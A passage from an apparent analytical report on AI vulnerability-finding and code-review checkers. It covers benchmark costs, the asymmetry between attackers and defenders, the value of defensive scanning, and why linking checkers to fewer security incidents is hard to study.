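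Tools that find vulnerabilities are now capable and cheap. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests models on finding and patching security bugs, the leading model scored 80.36% in early November 2026, at $3.66 per test. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.36% at $0.05 per test. These results suggest that the cost of running a model will stop few people from looking for flaws, and even a model as small as VulnLLM-R has found previously unknown ones. However, the scores don't measure how well models attack live systems, and a benchmark task is easier to grade than a search through an unfamiliar project.

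Attackers need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. False alarms also waste less of an attacker's time, because an attacker can try a suspected flaw on their own copy of the software and move on if it doesn't work. A checker with poor precision may therefore be useless to a busy development team but good enough for an attacker. Zhao points out that many developers use the same models, so the same mistakes turn up in different projects. An attacker who finds one pattern can search thousands of repositories for it.

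Defenders can search first, running the same tools before release with access to private code and to the people who know what it should do. A later scan also makes the choice of first checker matter less. If the owner's scan finds half of the missed flaws before any attacker does, A leaves 20 flaws and B leaves 10. B's 515 extra alarms then prevent only 10 harmful misses, so the break-even point doubles to about 52 alarms per harmful miss prevented. The scan helps only if the team also repairs the flaws and gets the repairs to its users, which AI tools don't necessarily speed up.

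The overall effect is probably that missed flaws do more harm to teams that publish code without scanning it, and less to teams that scan regularly and repair quickly. Small open-source projects may do worst, because their code is public and they have few people to handle reports.

### Whether a better checker means fewer incidents

No published study seems to link any kind of checker to fewer security incidents, and none compares critique-first checkers with classifiers on this measure. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's report, given without figures, that fewer merged changes needed bug fixes after it introduced its reviewer, but this didn't concern security. Meta's RADAR had low incident rates mainly on changes it had selected as low-risk. The Georgia Tech dashboard lists the AI tool that helped write each vulnerable change, and a useful start would be to add whether an AI checker had approved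 the change.

A direct study would be difficult because incidents are rare. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of missed flaws. In the two-checker example, A would lead to 0.4 incidents per 10,000 changes and B to 0.2. Even with 500,000 changes for each checker, the expected totals would be 20 and 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting missed flaws would require far fewer changes, since 10,000 per checker would give expected totals of 40 and 20. But auditors would have to find those flaws in the approved code, using methods that don't share the checkers' blind spots.
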